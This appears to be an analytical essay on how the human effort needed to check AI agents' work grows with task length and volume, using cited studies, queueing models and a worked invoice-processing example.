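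Sampling limits the cost of checking more tasks, but that cost still grows with the length of each task. Suppose the company gives the agent a job that takes 80 tool calls instead of eight, such as settling a year's account with a supplier. At the same 75 seconds per call, an expert needs 100 minutes to check one run. Checking a sample of 299 runs then costs nearly $50,000, compared with $5,000 for invoices.

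People may not increase their checking time in proportion to the length of a run. TRAIL's annotators spent only a third longer on programming traces than on research traces, which were much shorter.

### The argument that effort grows with task size

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models one person directing an agent through a task made up of E small decisions. For a share ν (the Greek letter nu) of those decisions, the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. Each decision also takes, on average, an amount c_v of human effort for verification, c_c for correcting errors and c_d for dividing the work into pieces. Total human effort H is then:

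H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better agent lowers the number in brackets, which Liang calls the coefficient. But as long as that number is above zero, a task twice as long takes twice the human effort. Liang compares this with Amdahl's law in computing. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, adding processors can't make it more than ten times faster.

The result depends on five assumptions.

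| Assumption | What Liang expects if it is false |
|---|---|
| The decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction settles many decisions, and effort may grow a little more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant | Effort still grows in proportion, because some decisions still need a person |
| Checking means inspecting the output | Automated tests or formal proofs could keep checking effort constant |
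| The person knows from the start what they want | If they find out along the way, they have to stay involved throughout |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | The effort of specifying could grow only with the logarithm of task size |

Liang acknowledges that proportional growth is more an assumption of the model than a result derived from it. In the paper's simulations, effort grew almost exactly in proportion to task size, but this was nearly inevitable because the program adds up an amount of effort for each decision. The outside studies that Liang cites in support measured coding speed, delivery and success rates, among other things, but not how human effort changes as tasks get longer.

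The assumption that matters most for checking is Liang's claim that meaningful verification requires a person to inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output. This is true for someone who wants to find every error, but someone who only wants to know how common errors are across many similar runs can check a sample whose size hardly depends on the number of runs.

Liang also argues that as agents become more reliable, the frequency of human checks falls only logarithmically, but the paper's own formula gives a much faster fall. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a person has to check every 22 steps to keep each stretch of work at least 80% likely to be free of errors. At 99.9%, the person can check every 223 steps, so a task of 1,000 steps needs about four checks instead of 45. If agents' error rates fall as fast as their tasks lengthen, the number of checks per task need not grow.

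### Many similar tasks

In Liang's model, E is the size of one task, so the model is less informative about a company that repeats a short task many times. The paper acknowledges that ν shrinks as people and agents handle more cases, but treats this as a shift in what counts as novel, not as a change in how effort grows.

This shift can change how fast checking effort grows for a company with many similar tasks. Suppose the chance that an invoice raises a new question for experts falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number already processed. If the first 10,000 invoices raised about 200 new questions, the first 100,000 would raise about 630, so ten times the volume would bring only about three times as many questions. The square root rule is invented, and the chance would fall more slowly at a company that keeps adding suppliers in new countries.

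The verification term doesn't shrink in the same way. Even if no invoice raised a new question, someone who wanted to catch every wrong payment would still have to check every payment, or have software do it. In Liang's own classification, human effort is roughly constant for routine work that software can verify, and proportional to volume for routine work that a person has to review. Invoice processing includes both kinds of work, because software can compare the amounts but a person may have to ask the warehouse what arrived.

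### A calculation where effort stayed nearly flat

*Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) describes a case in which human effort barely grew with the volume of work. Lundstrum, a physicist at Columbia University, used Claude for three calculations in quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Each calculation sums contributions from many diagrams, which represent the ways the particles can interact.

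Lundstrum first divided the work into small steps and had the agent use established mathematical software wherever possible. One step rewrites complicated expressions in a standard form. Lundstrum verified the code for this step by working out several cases by hand and requiring the agent to reproduce the answers. The agent could then apply verified code to hundreds of diagrams with few mistakes. Lundstrum calls the growth of human effort with the number of diagrams "remarkably flat".

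The physics also provides checks on the whole result that take little effort. For example, certain terms that depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice have to cancel in the final answer. In the first calculation, all four final checks revealed errors, all caused by wrong assumptions Claude made where the instructions were too loose. After Lundstrum fixed these, the results matched those of a collaborator who had done the calculation without Claude. For the third calculation, Lundstrum gave a new agent the instructions and code from the first. It took a few hours, and the parts that Lundstrum could compare with published results matched them on the first attempt.

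This is one expert's account, with no log of the hours spent. It is consistent with Liang's model, which allows constant effort when nothing is novel and software can verify the output. It also suggests that a skilled person can sometimes turn a hard problem into that kind of work. The diagrams were similar, the tools were already trustworthy, and the final checks took about as much effort for hundreds of diagrams as for 12. Without those checks, the errors in the first calculation might have gone unnoticed.

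The invoice company can copy part of this method. An expert could verify a program that compares amounts and dates, and the program would treat every invoice the same way. An agent that decides afresh how to read each delivery record is not guaranteed to be consistent, so verifying its work on one invoice gives much less evidence about the next. Cross-checks on the whole month are also weaker than in physics. Comparing the month's payments with suppliers' own statements would reveal a double payment, but not a payment for 100 boxes when 60 arrived, because the supplier's statement would also show 100.

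### A software company that doubled its output

Field data on checking come mostly from software development, where colleagues normally review a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

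| Measure | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. He and colleagues therefore report that the load per reviewer doubled. That figure counts all pull requests, but nearly a third got no human review by the end, so the number each person reviewed probably rose by less.

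Reviewers also did less on each pull request. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the shares in the table cover the same months as the volume figures, the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds while the total tripled.

Human checking at this company therefore grew more slowly than output, but that doesn't show that less checking was enough. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, and nobody counted the errors reviewers overlooked. The study also didn't log reviewing hours, so an approval without a comment may have followed 20 minutes of careful reading or none.

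Each AI-written change may also take more work to review. AI-written changes spent about 20% longer between the first human review and completion than other changes of similar size by the same author, and received about 9% more comments. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds.

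Open-source projects have similar gaps in human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did take place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects that develop AI, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. The rate for people who operate fleets of agents was already only about 50% before such agents came into use, and it then fell below 30%.

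*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) concludes that its results do not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties developers face when AI increases the volume of code to review. Its interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to review.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by as much as 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions sent out to users) by 30%. The 180% includes agents that work unattended, but the 30% doesn't, because the researchers could not measure those agents' effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%,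 still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further work. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that comes after it. If θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its supply from the previous stage rises by 1%, then even an unlimited supply multiplies the stage's output by at most:

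(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

With θ at 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

Reviewing may be the bottleneck, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. Demirer and colleagues did not measure review time, and their model assumes that the review needed grows in proportion to an agent's output. Testing, design and decisions about what to release also take human time. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, quotes Demirer attributing some of the bottlenecks to technical and mechanical tasks that AI does badly. Developers may also have put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases understates what they shipped. But new apps in four large app stores brought no increase in total use, so there is little sign of a large hidden gain.

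### Why a small rise in volume can cause long delays

A reviewer can fall behind well before the work exceeds what they can do in a day. Suppose one reviewer can clear six runs an hour, or one every 10 minutes on average. The simplest standard model of a queue, called M/M/1, assumes that runs arrive at random and independently of each other, that review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), that one person takes the runs in order of arrival, and that the queue has had time to settle. The average time a run spends waiting and in review is then:

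1 / (runs the reviewer can clear per hour − runs that arrive per hour)

| Runs arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time waiting and in review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3.3 hours |
| 6 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising arrivals from 5 to 5.7 an hour, a 14% increase, more than triples the delay. In practice, review times probably vary less than the model assumes. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the waiting part of the delay would halve. A reviewer who started with an empty queue would also take weeks to reach the 3.3-hour average. But if suppliers send most of their invoices at the end of the month, delays then would be longer than those in the table.

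The same formula shows why a reviewer under pressure might start to skim. With 5.7 runs arriving each hour, cutting the average review from 10 minutes to 9 would reduce the delay from 3.3 hours to about one, and the average backlog, counting the run under review, from about 19 runs to about six. A manager who tracks only delays would consider this a success even if the reviews had become less careful.

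The data from He and colleagues look like those of a review queue near capacity. Before output rose sharply, 90% of the pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests fell sooner, because the company let more of them skip human review.

Larger teams can handle a similar workload per reviewer with less delay. If volume rises tenfold, from 5 runs an hour to 50, nine reviewers sharing one queue can clear the runs with an average delay of about 21 minutes, compared with an hour for the single reviewer. Reviewing hours still grow in proportion to volume, but the company needs slightly less spare capacity for each run.

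### Where future experts will come from

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the problem to the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Agents will therefore be able to do more and more work that people can't afford to check. They expect competition to push companies to use that work unchecked, because the companies keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

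They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, for two reasons. Like the industry analyst Fern Halper, they worry that a company that automates its entry-level jobs will stop training the people who would later check its agents, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". In the second, the "Codifier's Curse", experts write down what they know, and those records are used to train the systems that replace them. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports that research cited in the paper found a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That figure alone isn't enough to predict how many experts there will be in ten years, since young people may enter other jobs that teach the same skills.

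The argument is a theoretical model, and its weakest point is the assumption that verification will continue to take a lot of effort. Lundstrum's calculations show that an expert can sometimes greatly reduce the effort needed to check each item. Catalini and colleagues allow for this, recommending better monitoring tools and simulated practice for trainees. They are more sceptical about having AI check other AI, because both systems may miss the same errors. Lundstrum's final checks relied on physics rather than a second model's output.

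Both of their concerns apply to the invoice company. At 100,000 invoices a month, the checklist scheme would need about 3,250 expert hours, or roughly 20 full-time experts. The 60 or more reviewers are the obvious people to train for those jobs, but answering ten fixed questions all day doesn't teach them to process an invoice. The experts also turn their hardest cases into new checklist items, which leaves fewer such cases for trainees to practise on.

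This is an argument for keeping some junior staff even when software is cheaper. At 10,000 invoices, the checklist scheme costs about $32,000 a month more than automated flagging. If the reviewers spend part of their time on partial deliveries and escalations under an expert's supervision, the company can count part of that difference as the cost of training its next experts. If they only answer the checklist questions, the extra money buys little training.

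### How to measure the growth rate

The most useful measurement would be simple: log the checking hours for each run as volume rises, and count the errors that checkers miss. None of the studies above did both. With total checking hours H and monthly volumes V at two points in time, the growth rate is:

b = log(H₂ / H₁) / log(V₂ / V₁)

Hours grow in proportion to volume when b is 1 and stay constant when b is 0. The checklist scheme takes about 1,325 hours for 10,000 invoices, including the experts' time. If 100,000 invoices took 13,250 hours, b would be 1. If they took 5,000 hours, b would be 0.58.

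The log should include all the time spent reading runs, handling escalations, auditing, and maintaining the checklists and the flagging software. A company that logged only the reviewers' time might think checking effort had stopped growing when the work had moved to the experts. The log should also record the number of tool calls in each run, to separate the effect of more tasks from that of longer ones.

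Missed errors are harder to count. The company could plant known faults at each volume and see how many the checkers find. About 390 planted faults per volume would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, and reading them would cost about $975 in reviewers' time per volume. Supplier complaints over the following months would also reveal real faults that nobody thought to plant.

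The company could keep one version of the agent for a few weeks and randomly assign reviewers to slower and faster queues. A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because volume usually rises over the same months in which the agent changes and the reviewers gain experience. If reviewers in the faster queues spend less time on each run and still find the same share of planted faults, the company can safely let its checking hours grow more slowly than its volume. If they find a smaller share, the company would save hours but let more wrong payments through.
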